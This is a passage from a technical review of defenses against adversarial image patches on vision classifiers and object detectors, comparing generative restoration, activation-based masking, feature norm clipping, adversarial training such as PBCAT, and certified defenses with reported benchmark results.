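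For the physical test, Kang and colleagues computed the attacks digitally, printed them as stickers and put them on ten kinds of real object. Over several angles and distances, with 256 frames for each, DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9–41.8% to 73.8–80.9%. On face recognition, it raised accuracy against the sticker attack from 42.8% to 60.7%. Faces are a hard case for restoration because the restored features have to match the right person as well as look plausible.

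DIFFender did much worse in the independent benchmark of person detectors by Zheng and colleagues. It raised mean AP from 30.74 to 56.23, while Segment and Complete reached 60.88 and local gradients smoothing 71.58. Against one naturalistic patch, DIFFender lowered AP from 73.48 to 67.51. The main problem was locating the patch. The intersection over union between DIFFender's masks and the true patches, pooled over all images, was at most 13.8% for each of five representative attacks. DIFFender also lowered clean AP from 92.70 to 86.55, the largest loss among the nine defenses compared. These figures may somewhat understate its performance, because the published code was incomplete and the benchmark team had to rebuild parts of the method from the paper.

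### NutNet

An autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If it has learned to reconstruct only ordinary scenes, a large reconstruction error should indicate something foreign in the image. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tested such a detector on small pictures of digits and objects. It kept some of its effectiveness against adaptive patches, but tended to do worse on more complex datasets.

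NutNet, the defense in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), makes the task easier by dividing a 416 × 416 image into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels and reconstructing each one separately. A patch that covers a tiny share of the image can completely fill several blocks. The team chose this block size because it estimated that an effective patch is usually at least one thirtieth of the image's height. Smaller blocks catch smaller patches but raise more false alarms.

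An autoencoder trained only on clean blocks may learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches. Lin and colleagues therefore also train on clean images with random noise pasted onto them, scaled and stretched into various patterns. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the clean images and, for the altered ones, an output of noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. NutNet's training uses no actual adversarial patches.

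To locate a patch, NutNet computes two masks. The first, m₁, marks every block whose average reconstruction error exceeds one threshold. The second, m₂, marks every pixel whose own error exceeds another. The final mask is their product:

m = m₁ ⊙ m₂

NutNet marks a pixel as suspect only if both the pixel and its block have large reconstruction errors. The block mask screens out stray errors elsewhere in the scene, and the pixel mask follows the patch's outline. NutNet then greys out the marked pixels. Although it is a generative defense, it uses its reconstruction only to find the patch, not to restore the image.

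Lin and colleagues tested six detectors and reported that NutNet raised AP under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6. Under appearing attacks, where a lower score is better, it lowered AP from 80.1 to 2.0. They reported a 0.4% loss on clean images.

Zheng and colleagues largely confirmed NutNet's protection. It had the highest mean AP in their benchmark, 76.53, though PAD (76.12) and NAPGuard (75.94) were close behind. Its worst average on any single attack and detector was 55.79, the best of the nine defenses, while PAD's was 40.99. NutNet lowered clean AP by 3.3 points, more than Lin and colleagues had reported.

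Jing and colleagues got far weaker results with NutNet. With the detector DETR, NutNet lowered AP against 10 of the 11 patches they tried, and against two naturalistic patches it wrongly marked a noticeable area in 99.65% of images. NutNet's block size depends on the size of the input image, so different image sizes may explain some of the disagreement. An operator should test NutNet on pictures from the actual camera before relying on it.

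### SATED

These false alarms motivated SATED. AP can remain high after a defense blacks out faces and shop windows, because the detector may still find every pedestrian, but the image becomes useless for anything else. Jing and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to locators that examine texture without considering what a region depicts.

SATED instead gives the image to a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, that other researchers had further trained to locate objects. The prompt describes a patch as a small region that is placed to mislead a vision system and does not fit the scene in style or meaning. The model first lists candidates, then reconsiders any that relate to their surroundings. It outputs an explanation, a box and point for each remaining candidate, and an instruction for removing the patches. The Segment Anything Model turns the boxes and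 points into a precise mask, and FLUX.1-fill, a text-guided generative model, repaints the masked area. The defense needs no training on patches.

With YOLOv8, average AP over 11 patches was 67.1 without a defense, 84.1 with PAD and 92.9 with SATED. Against the patch labeled P1, SATED wrongly marked a noticeable area in 1.04% of images, compared with 93.06% for PAD. Reconsidering the candidates cut SATED's rate for another patch from 1.74% to 0.35%.

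SATED's advantage over PAD comes more from better filling than from better masks. On the four patches for which the paper gives both figures, SATED led PAD by 13.7 points of AP. When SATED used black filling, as PAD does, the lead was 5.2 points.

There is less evidence from physical tests. On the APRICOT photographs, SATED reduced ASR from 7.97% to 2.25%, almost the same as NutNet's 2.29%. Segment and Complete, which Liu and colleagues had trained on photographs from this collection, did very slightly better. Jing and colleagues show examples from their own videos of printed patches but give no success rate.

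Other recent work has gone back to simple masking. *AntiStyler* (2026) marks pixels that have a "random" style typical of attacks, cleans up the mask with a series of filters and covers the region. The stated reasons for this approach are that earlier defenses harm clean images and are too slow for real-time detection.

### Attacks on the generator and invented content

A generator is itself a neural network, so an attacker can optimize a patch against it. Lin and colleagues reply that an autoencoder that can only reconstruct ordinary blocks should fail on a patch, just as no input will easily make a network that can only draw cats draw a car. The attacker then has to find a pattern that NutNet reconstructs well and that still fools the detector, and Lin and colleagues argue that these two aims conflict.

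The two requirements probably conflict to some extent, but the argument does not rule out a pattern that satisfies both. Zheng and colleagues found NutNet more susceptible to adaptive attacks than DIFFender, whose random noise makes such patches harder to optimize. But DIFFender repaints only what it has first detected, so an attacker who defeats the quick locating step avoids the restoration. Jing and colleagues state that an adaptive attack had almost no effect on SATED, but they give neither the attack's design nor any numbers, so there is little reason to rely on this claim.

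The generator can also fail when no one attacks it. It might paint background over a person mostly covered by the patch, or add a person who was never there. Designers have responded by trying to make the result look realistic. Kang and colleagues train their prompts to bring the restored image close to the clean one, and Jing and colleagues tell the generator to leave other areas unchanged. Neither paper's main experiments measure how often the restored region contains an invented object.

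AP is a poor substitute for such a measurement because the tests of hiding attacks use patches on real people, so a generator that simply tends to paint people would score well. One of SATED's instructions to the generator is to remove "the flower-like patches on the four people", which specifies that people should be there. If the language model had misidentified a coat stand as a person, the same kind of instruction might lead the generator to paint a person in its place.

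The appearing-attack test by Zheng and colleagues comes closer, because it uses pictures without people. With the SSD detector, AP for the false "person" rose from 2.99 without a defense to 12.58 with DIFFender. But it also rose to 12.01 with Zmask, which masks regions without generating anything, so the increase isn't enough to show that DIFFender invented people. A useful test would put patches on empty scenes, restore the images, and count every new object the detector reports.

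## Suppressing the patch's activations inside the network

The defenses described so far change the image before it reaches the model. Another approach instead limits the patch's effect inside the network. Each layer of a vision network produces a feature map, a grid in which every position holds a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes one part of the image. These numbers are the network's activations.

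The approach rests on the claim that a small patch can outweigh the rest of an image only by producing unusually strong activations. If so, limiting strong activations also limits the patch's influence, whatever the patch looks like. A naturalistic patch might evade a defense that locates patches by their odd textures, but it would still need strong activations to change the model's output.

### Why universal patches produce large feature vectors

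Yu and colleagues work this claim out for convolutional classifiers, in which each layer combines neighbouring positions of the layer before. Many of them end with global average pooling, which averages the feature vectors fᵢⱼ over all h × w positions of the last feature map. The classifier computes a score for each class y from that average:

F(y) = (1/hw) Σ fᵢⱼ · w_y + b_y

Here w_y is the weight vector for the class and b_y is a constant. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the last map normally has 7 × 7 = 49 positions, and each counts equally. One position can therefore decide the answer only if the length of its vector, called the norm and written ‖fᵢⱼ‖, is much greater than that of the others.

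A patch could do without long vectors if it strongly influenced all 49 positions. A deep network's receptive fields are in theory large enough for that, but in practice a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve from the centre of a receptive field to its edge. The patch therefore changes a few positions a lot and the rest only slightly.

To estimate how large the change must be, Yu and colleagues write f̃ᵢⱼ for the clean vector at each position and f*ᵢⱼ for the change the patch makes to it. They assume that the clean vectors point exactly towards the true class and that the patch's changes point in the most harmful direction. They also assume that the target class's weight vector is perpendicular to the true class's and no longer. The wrong class can then win only if

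√2 Σ‖f*ᵢⱼ‖ > Σ‖f̃ᵢⱼ‖

If all 49 clean vectors have length 1, the changes must add up to at least 34.6. That is an average of at least 8.7 per position if the patch affects four positions, but only 0.71 if it affects all 49.

Yu and colleagues used the measured receptive fields of ResNet-50 to predict that the largest change would be at least 2.2 times the average clean norm. The prediction held for 99.2% of the images they tested with LaVAN patches covering 5% of the picture. This result supports the claim better than the derivation does, because the derivation relies on idealized assumptions. The effect also grew with depth, from an average ratio of 1.05 in an early layer to 3.39 in the last one.

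### Feature norm clipping

The defense that Yu and colleagues built on this analysis, feature norm clipping, shortens any vector that is too long compared with the others in the same image. If m is the average norm over all positions of a feature map, the clipped vector is

gᵢⱼ = (fᵢⱼ / ‖fᵢⱼ‖) · min(‖fᵢⱼ‖, αm)

The vector keeps its direction, but its length cannot exceed α times the average. The team set α between 1.0 and 1.2.

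Suppose a small feature map has nine positions, and the vector at each position holds two numbers, the evidence for "banana" and for "toaster". Eight positions hold (1, 0), and the position under the patch holds (0, 12). The average norm is (8 + 12)/9 = 2.22, so with α = 1, clipping shortens the patch's vector to 2.22 and leaves the other eight unchanged.

| | Vector at the patch | Average of all nine | Answer |
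|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | (0, 12) | (0.89, 1.33) | Toaster |
| After clipping | (0, 2.22) | (0.89, 0.25) | Banana |

Yu and colleagues clip after every main block of the network because the patch's influence builds up with depth. Clipping has no parameters to train, so the only setup is one more pass of the training data through the network to adjust its normalization statistics.

They used adaptive attacks on every defense, although the paper calls them "white-box". The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

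| Defense | Clean | Brown's patch | LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 69.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Digital watermarking | 42.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 |
| PatchGuard | 67.0 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Feature norm clipping, α = 1.1 | 73.3 | 59.6 | 59.5 |

Local gradients smoothing gave almost no protection. The comparison is less fair to PatchGuard, which requires a network with small receptive fields. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, PatchGuard and clipping had nearly the same accuracy under attack, about 55%. Combining clipping with a form of adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 68.0% against Brown's patch.

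Clipping lowers clean accuracy because it also shortens the long vectors that ordinary objects produce. The defense can fail when the true object produces weak features. In one failure, the correct label was "chocolate sauce", and Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce had too little texture to outweigh even the clipped patch.

Their analysis assumes a universal patch, whose effect is nearly the same in every image. When they optimized a separate patch for each image, accuracy fell from 58.3% to 50.6% at α = 1.0. They could not explain why the defense still worked that well.

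Clipping also shrinks the gradients that an attacker uses to improve the patch. Yu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the patch has less influence, but smaller gradients may also make effective patches harder to find without ruling them out. A more persistent attacker could therefore push accuracy below these figures. The tests used digital patches rather than printed ones.

The direct successor is feature norm suppressing, which Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*. The code, which jschenthu published as *FNS*, uses patches that cover 10% of each CIFAR-10 image, twice the share in the LaVAN tests on ImageNet.

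### Using strong activations to find the patch

A defense can also use strong activations to locate the patch. *Defending Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detection via Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2022) applies this idea to object detectors. Its defense relies on characteristics that different patches share in a detector's deep features, and has two parts, APE-masking and APE-refinement. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call its robustness remarkable in both digital and physical tests, but this is a general verdict, not a measurement that can be used to compare the defense with clipping.

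Zmask, the defense in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), compares each activation with its normal range. The team ran 500 clean images through the network and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, meaning each entry of the feature vector. For a new image, Zmask converts every activation h into a Z-score:

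z = (h − μ)/σ

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 5 gets a score of 6. Zmask then locates the patch in four steps.

1. It averages the scores over large windows and then over smaller ones, multiplying each result by the one before. Isolated high scores fade, while connected regions remain.
2. It combines the results into one heatmap for the shallow layers and another dominated by the deep layers. The shallow map outlines regions precisely but also marks harmless ones, whereas the deep map is blurry but better at picking out patches.
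3. It uses the deep map to select regions of the shallow map and turns the result into a mask. This step has only eight trained parameters.
4. It computes the average over-activation inside the mask. If this exceeds a threshold, Zmask blacks out the region in the original image. Otherwise the image stays as it was.

Rossolini and colleagues tested three object detectors on COCO and three segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of driving scenes. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and mean IoU is its IoU averaged over classes. The table covers the largest patches, which were 200 × 200 pixels on COCO and 8.6% of the image on Cityscapes. These attacks weren't adaptive. AP is lower than in most earlier tables because COCO's version averages over stricter overlap requirements.

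| Network and measure | Clean, no defense | Clean, Zmask | Patch, no defense | Patch, Zmask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, AP | 35.7 | 35.7 | 16.4 | 30.0 |
| SSD, AP | 26.4 | 25.3 | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| RetinaNet, AP | 35.9 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| DDRNet, mean IoU | 77.8 | 77.8 | 53.2 | 69.1 |
| BiseNet, mean IoU | 68.7 | 68.4 | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| ICNet, mean IoU | 78.5 | 78.5 | 43.0 | 74.7 |

With no defense, a random pattern of the same size lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 30.8. The optimized patch lowered it to 30.0 with Zmask in place, so the patch did little more harm than covering the same area would.

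For printed patches, the team measured how well Zmask's score separated APRICOT photographs from 1,000 clean COCO photographs. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random patched photograph scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.986 for Faster R-CNN and 0.987 for RetinaNet. That is an excellent result for detecting patches, although some of the separation may come from other differences between the two collections. The test also didn't measure whether the object detector's output was correct after masking. In the appearing-attack test by Zheng and colleagues, SSD did worse with Zmask than with no defense.

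### Limits on attention

Vision transformers need a different limit. A transformer divides the image into small squares called tokens, and its self-attention layers update each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, including itself. The weights depend on how well a "query" from one token matches a "key" from another, and they add up to 1.

With nine tokens and equal matching scores, each token gets a weight of 1/9. If a patch raises one token's score by 5, that token's weight becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 8), or about 95%. That token's feature vector can have an ordinary length, so clipping norms would not help. The patch also influences distant parts of the image directly, without the bell-shaped decline that Yu and colleagues rely on.

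The attack in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) makes the queries of all tokens attend to a single key that the patch controls. Patches covering 0.5% of the image reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to as little as 0%, and reduced the AP of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, to below 3.

Mu and Wagner's workshop paper *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (2021) proposed making the attention layer itself more robust. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) defends segmentation models by limiting how much attention any one token can receive and randomly dropping some attention connections. In the paper's experiments, this improved robustness against several patch attacks.

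Even with a limit on each token, an attacker can add up the weights of several. If tokens are 16 × 16 pixels, a 32 × 32 pixel patch fills four tokens when aligned with the grid and touches nine when offset in both directions.

### Spreading the activations over a larger area

The same problem affects feature norm clipping. An attacker who controls more positions needs less strength at each. In the banana example, suppose the patch controls k of the nine positions and gives each a "toaster" vector of length L. Without clipping, "toaster" wins if L exceeds (9 − k)/k. With one clipping layer at α = 1, L must exceed ((9 − k)/k)².

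| Positions under the patch | Length needed without clipping | Length needed with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

Clipping makes the attack eight times harder when the patch reaches one position but only 25% harder when it reaches four, partly because the defense calculates its limit from the image's own average, which the patch raises. PatchGuard instead restricts the number of positions a patch can reach.

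Yu and colleagues tested a mild form of spreading by stretching the patch without enlarging it. Accuracy was 58.3% for a square patch, 58.1% for one twice as wide as high, and 55.4% for one four times as wide as high, which spanned more than 44% of the image's width. The loss in accuracy was small, but Zhang and colleagues later found that clipping lost its advantage when the patch was larger.

Rossolini and colleagues reply that an attacker cannot weaken the activations without also weakening the patch. They tested this by optimizing patches both to harm the model and to keep its activations normal. The more weight they gave to normal activations, the less harm the patches did.

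They also ran two adaptive attacks on Zmask. One tried to corrupt the mask, and the other to keep the over-activation score below the threshold so that Zmask would not mask anything. Neither did more damage than the ordinary patch. The segmentation network performed best when the patches escaped detection entirely, so these patches had evaded the defense by becoming harmless.

This is good evidence for the reply. Zmask has an advantage over clipping here because it compares activations with those from clean images rather than with the attacked image's own average. But the main paper reports adaptive results only for DDRNet, the segmentation network that ordinary patches harmed least. The attacks also used a single connected patch. Several smaller patches placed far apart would be a harder test, because Zmask's averaging over large windows favors connected regions and might dilute each patch's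 signal.

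## Adversarial training against patches

Most of the defenses described so far add a step to a trained model. Adversarial training instead adjusts the model's weights by training it on images with patches until it gives the correct answers. The finished model runs like any other, with no separate locator or generator for an attacker to defeat.

### The objective and why it is costly

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the goal as a minimization over the model's weights w:

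minimize over w: E [ max over P, δ of L(f(x'; w), y) ] + E [ L(f(x; w), y) ]

Here x' is again the patched image, and y is the correct label. The loss L grows as the model f gives y less probability. The inner maximization simulates the attack by finding the position P and content δ that most increase the current model's loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to reduce that loss. The second term keeps the model accurate on clean images, which make up half of each training batch.

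Finding the patch's content is fairly easy because the gradient shows how to change each pixel. Its position is harder to choose because the best content depends on it, so an exhaustive search would have to optimize a separate pattern for every position. For a 70 × 70 pixel patch in a 224 × 224 image, trying only every fifth pixel in each direction still leaves 31 × 31 = 961 positions. At 50 gradient steps per position, the search would take 48,050 steps for one image, and it must start again whenever the model's weights change.

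### Training classifiers on patches

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, avoid most of this work by searching for the patch's position first and its pattern second. They slide a plain grey rectangle over the image, note where it raises the loss most, and optimize a pattern only there. In the example above, that takes 961 quick checks and 50 gradient steps. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and checks only those. Both versions assume that a grey rectangle and an optimized pattern do the most harm in the same place, which need not be true.

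The team also trained models against faint noise over the whole image, which was the standard form of adversarial training at the time. The noise could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and the training rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The table shows accuracy in percent on photographs of ten people when a universal patch covers a given share of the image.

| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
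|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30 | 80.69 | 41.21 | 19.41 | 9.76 | 5.75 |
| Whole-image noise | 94.15 | 48.26 | 34.38 | 28.85 | 23.54 | 19.02 |
| Rectangles of 100 × 50 | 99.30 | 98.72 | 97.83 | 97.18 | 81.24 | 24.19 |
| Squares of 70 × 70 | 99.41 | 98.37 | 97.29 | 96.53 | 63.23 | 44.14 |

Training on rectangles almost eliminated the effect of patches covering up to 15% of the image, a size somewhat larger than those used in training. It gave little protection against patches covering 25%. Training on noise was, on balance, harmful against the smaller patches.

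The trained models also withstood attacks of other shapes. Against a set of small stickers on stop signs, accuracy was 25% with ordinary training, 42.5% with noise training and 90.5% with rectangle training. This test used only 40 signs and, like the other attacks, was digital. Rectangle training also lowered clean accuracy on the full set of traffic signs from 98.69% to 92.51%. Training with the faster search lowered it less, to 95.82%, but accuracy under attack was 84%.

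Rao and colleagues search for the patch's position and content together. The patch starts at a random place. After each change to its content, they try moving it two pixels up, down, left and right, and keep the move that raises the loss most. Because they test all four directions, each step takes five forward passes through the network instead of one. A faster version tests one random direction and takes two passes.

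The next table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, calculated from the paper's error rates. The attack optimizes an 8 × 8 patch (6.25% of the image) separately for each image and tests all four directions at every step.

| Training patches | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 1.2 |
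| Random colours, random position | 90.9 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 20.1 |
| Optimized, fixed position | 89.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 6.1 |
| Optimized, random position | 90.9 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 83.6 |
| Optimized, one direction tested | 91.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 89.6 |
| Optimized, four directions tested | 91.2 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 |

Training on images partly covered with random colours helped very little. Training with patches fixed in one corner was not much better, because the attacker could use another position. The model trained with the four-direction search also withstood universal patches, reaching 90.9% accuracy in one test, compared with 25.2% for the ordinary model.

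It is less clear whether the position search justifies its extra computation. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 50 forward passes per image, training with random positions reached 64.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 43.5% for the four-direction search. Random positions also beat the best result in the table, because that method could use all 50 passes to improve the patch's content. On traffic signs, the one-direction search still led, with 89.6% against 80.0% for random positions.

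This training caused almost no loss of clean accuracy, unlike in Wu and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs. One reason may be that Rao and colleagues kept every patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, where they assumed the essential features would be. They found that accuracy dropped significantly without this restriction, which a real attacker has no reason to follow.

Metzen and colleagues proposed meta adversarial training in 2021 to deal with the best patch changing as the model's weights change. It uses meta-learning, which generally means learning starting points that need only a little adjustment for each new case. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one training step as trying p candidate patches on the image, computing the loss and then updating the patch once, which takes p + 1 passes.

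Object detectors make all three methods more expensive because one image can contain many objects, each with its own patch. Li and colleagues estimate the number of passes for n objects as follows, where k is the number of content steps and t the number of positions tried:

- Rao and colleagues: n × k × (1 + t)
- Wu and colleagues: n × (t + k)
- Metzen and colleagues: n × (p + 1)

For ten people, 25 content steps and four directions, the first formula gives 1,250 passes. With 30 candidate positions and 50 content steps, the second gives 800. The factor n applies when the trainer optimizes each object's patch separately, so a method that updates all the patches in one pass can need far fewer passes.

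### How far noise training protects a detector

Training against faint noise needs no position search, since the noise covers the whole image. AdvOD, by Xiao Li, Hang Chen and Xiaolin Hu, applies this training to object detectors. Its designers had tested it only against noise, but Li and colleagues found that with Faster R-CNN it also raised AP against one of Thys and colleagues' square patches from 37.3 to 56.1. Adversarial Spectrum Defense, by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, uses a detector trained this way after its masking step.

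A rough calculation suggests why some protection carries over to patches. Changing every pixel by 4/255, the limit in this kind of training, produces the same total change as altering 1.6% of the pixels by the full brightness range. A detector that has become less sensitive to small changes across the whole image should therefore also be less sensitive to a small patch. But a patch concentrates its change in one place and alters each pixel there by much more than anything in training.

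The benefit also depends on the detector. The table gives AP against the square patch for three detectors of different designs, with the attack optimized on each defended model.

| Detector | Ordinary training | AdvOD | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

Noise training lowered the FCOS detector's AP by 24 points, much as it had lowered accuracy on faces in Wu and colleagues' test. A detector hardened against noise is therefore not necessarily safer against patches.

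### PBCAT

PBCAT trains the detector on patches and faint noise together. The altered training image is

x' = x + (M ⊙ δₚ) + δ_g

where δₚ is a strong local pattern, M is a mask that selects where it applies, and δ_g is noise of at most 4/255 over the whole image. Li and colleagues wanted the noise to cover the places where no training patch happened to fall, and to prepare the detector for attacks larger than a patch.

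PBCAT gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. It places the patch at a random point near the centre of the object's bounding box, because a detector trained with patches in a fixed place might learn to infer the box from the patch. The side of the patch is √2/5, or about 28%, of the box's diagonal.

The method then divides the patch into an 8 × 8 grid of squares. For each square, it calculates the average size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly small changes there would affect the loss. It keeps the 32 squares with the largest averages and drops the rest. The remaining squares form a scattered pattern with the same total area as an ordinary patch whose side is one fifth of the box's diagonal. In the earlier example of a 50 × 120 box, the full patch measures about 37 × 37 pixels, and the selected squares cover the same area as a 26 × 26 patch.

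This selection replaces the trial-and-error search over positions. One backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in the image and for the detector's weights, so PBCAT updates the weights, the patches and the noise together. It repeats this eight times on each batch and, to limit the total computation, goes through the dataset one eighth as many times. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours with AdvOD.

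The table shows what each part contributes on Faster R-CNN. AdvOD is the noise-only case. The last two columns give results from digital tests in which the pattern covers a person's clothing.

| Training | Square patch | Tiled clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Noise alone (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
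| Whole patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the squares, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half chosen by gradient, and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on whole patches alone gave no protection against a patch, although similar training had worked well for classifiers. Average precision was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Part of the reason may be that PBCAT lets pixels in the training patches change by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, while the attacker may set a pixel to any value.

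Combining whole patches with noise worked much better against the square patch than using either alone, but worse than noise alone against both kinds of clothing. Choosing the squares by gradient removed this weakness. PBCAT's reported score against the tiled texture is 60.2 in the main comparison but 63.3 in two of the ablation tests. This difference is small compared with PBCAT's gain over AdvOD, which is 29.7 points using the lower score.

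Li and colleagues also attacked detectors for all 80 kinds of object in COCO, placing on every object an optimized patch that covered 1% to 5% of its bounding box. AP was 18.4 with ordinary training, 30.7 with AdvOD and 37.8 with PBCAT. Two patches from other researchers, optimized on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, had little effect on the PBCAT version, which scored 90.9 and 86.3 against them. In videos of people wearing adversarial clothes, the PBCAT version detected the people in most frames.

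PBCAT's lead over other defenses on the square patch is smaller than the paper's discussion implies. Li and colleagues name Segment and Complete, at 57.1, as the best of the defenses that do not use adversarial training, but Jedi scored 64.4 in their own results, which leaves PBCAT ahead by 13.2 points.

Adversarial training reduced AP on clean images only slightly on the Inria pedestrian photographs, from 96.2 with ordinary training to 95.9 with AdvOD and 95.4 with PBCAT. On computer-generated pictures of people, AdvOD and PBCAT both raised clean AP from 86.4 to 92.5. The paper reports clean AP only for person detection, not for the other 79 kinds of object.

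A greater concern is that the result depends heavily on the settings. Keeping 30% of the small squares instead of half lowered AP against the square patch from 77.6 to 51.3, below the result for noise alone. Keeping 70% lowered it to 63.0. In a version with 16 larger squares, doubling the side length of the training patch cut AP from 78.3 to 63.4, perhaps because larger patches hide too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they use to report PBCAT's success, so PBCAT could well score lower against a new attack.

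PBCAT also needs a good starting network, so the team used detectors whose backbones had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. They left out YOLO detectors, which are common targets in patch research, because no such backbone was available for them.

### A trained border around the image

In 2022, Yu, Lee and colleagues proposed the universal defensive frame, which surrounds every image with the same border. The designers optimize the border's pixels to help the detector resist patches, and they can leave the detector's weights unchanged. The border can help because pixels in one part of an image can affect how a network interprets another part, which is also how a patch can do harm.

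An attacker who knows the frame can optimize a patch with it in place. When Li and colleagues did this on Faster R-CNN, AP was 19.3, compared with 37.3 for the same detector without the frame. The frame also cut clean AP from 96.2 to 69.1 on the Inria photographs, but only from 86.4 to 84.9 on the computer-generated pictures. Li and colleagues had adapted the published code to their own tests, and the large loss on photographs suggests that the frame suited this detector poorly. This is still a poor result for a defense meant to work without retraining.

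### Training on one known patch

The inner maximization matters because a model can learn to resist one patch without becoming much more robust to others. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show how large this difference can be in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, which studies vision-language models (models that relate pictures to text) on infrared images. Their patch is a grid of curved lines placed on a person, and the attack succeeds if the model assigns any label other than "person".

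Without a defense, the patch succeeded on 94.33% of images. Training the model on images with randomly moved and distorted copies of this patch cut its success rate to 15.33%. A new patch optimized against the trained model succeeded on 78.00% of images, recovering about four fifths of the drop.

Judged by the first test alone, adversarial training would have looked like the best defense in the study. With digital watermarking, the original patch succeeded 45.33% of the time, or 24.67% when the defense was given the patch's approximate location. But Hu and colleagues did not re-optimize the patch against watermarking, so the comparison does not show which defense would hold up better against an adaptive attacker.

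The result is also weaker evidence against adversarial training in general than it may seem. The training never searched for a new worst-case patch as the model changed, and it adjusted only a small set of added weights, leaving the main network fixed. Rao et al. and Li et al. kept updating their patches during training, and their models performed far better than ordinary ones against newly optimized attacks.

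### Attacks on a trained model

Adversarial training is easier to test than most locators. Many locators use a threshold to decide which pixels to mask. A small change in a pixel usually leaves the mask unchanged, so attackers can't use the gradient to learn how to avoid detection. They have to substitute an approximation, and if the attack fails, the reason may be a poor approximation rather than the strength of the defense.

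An adversarially trained model has no step that blocks the gradient, so an attacker can follow it through the whole network, as Li and colleagues did with PBCAT. A failed attack is therefore better evidence of real robustness, provided the attack was strong enough.

Testing with too weak an attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. When Rao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model trained with random patch positions, accuracy was 83.6% after 10 optimization steps and 81.9% after 100, but fell to 62.1% after 500 and 42.8% after 1,000. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have concluded that the attack had reached its limit. Starting the 100-step attack from 30 random patterns instead of three also lowered accuracy, from 81.9% to 67.0%. Li and colleagues ran their person-detection attacks with settings the attacks' designers had chosen for undefended detectors, so a longer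 search might reduce PBCAT's scores as well.

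## Certified defenses that limit how much of the model a patch can reach

Nearly all the defenses described so far are empirical, so a stronger attack may break them. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers any attack within the threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

### What a certificate guarantees

Let g be the defended model and A(x) the set of all images that an attacker can make from x with one patch of the assumed size. A certificate for x means that

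g(x') = g(x) for every x' in A(x)

A certificate shows only that no patch can change the model's answer. If the model labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and no patch can change that label, the certificate is valid even though the label is wrong. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, warn users not to confuse robustness with correctness. Certified accuracy avoids this confusion by counting only certified images that the model labels correctly.

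A certificate is still informative if the camera image already contains a patch. The attacked image x' differs from the clean image x only inside one patch region, so if x' has a certificate, the model must give x the same label.

The guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of attack. When Levine and Feizi tested their certified model against faint noise over the whole image, it was less accurate than an undefended one. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a defense certified against small changes to every pixel. With a certified limit of 8/255, the attack's wrongly labeled images received certificates more often than natural images did. That attack did not use patches, but it is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a general sign that nobody has tampered with an image.

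### Interval bound propagation

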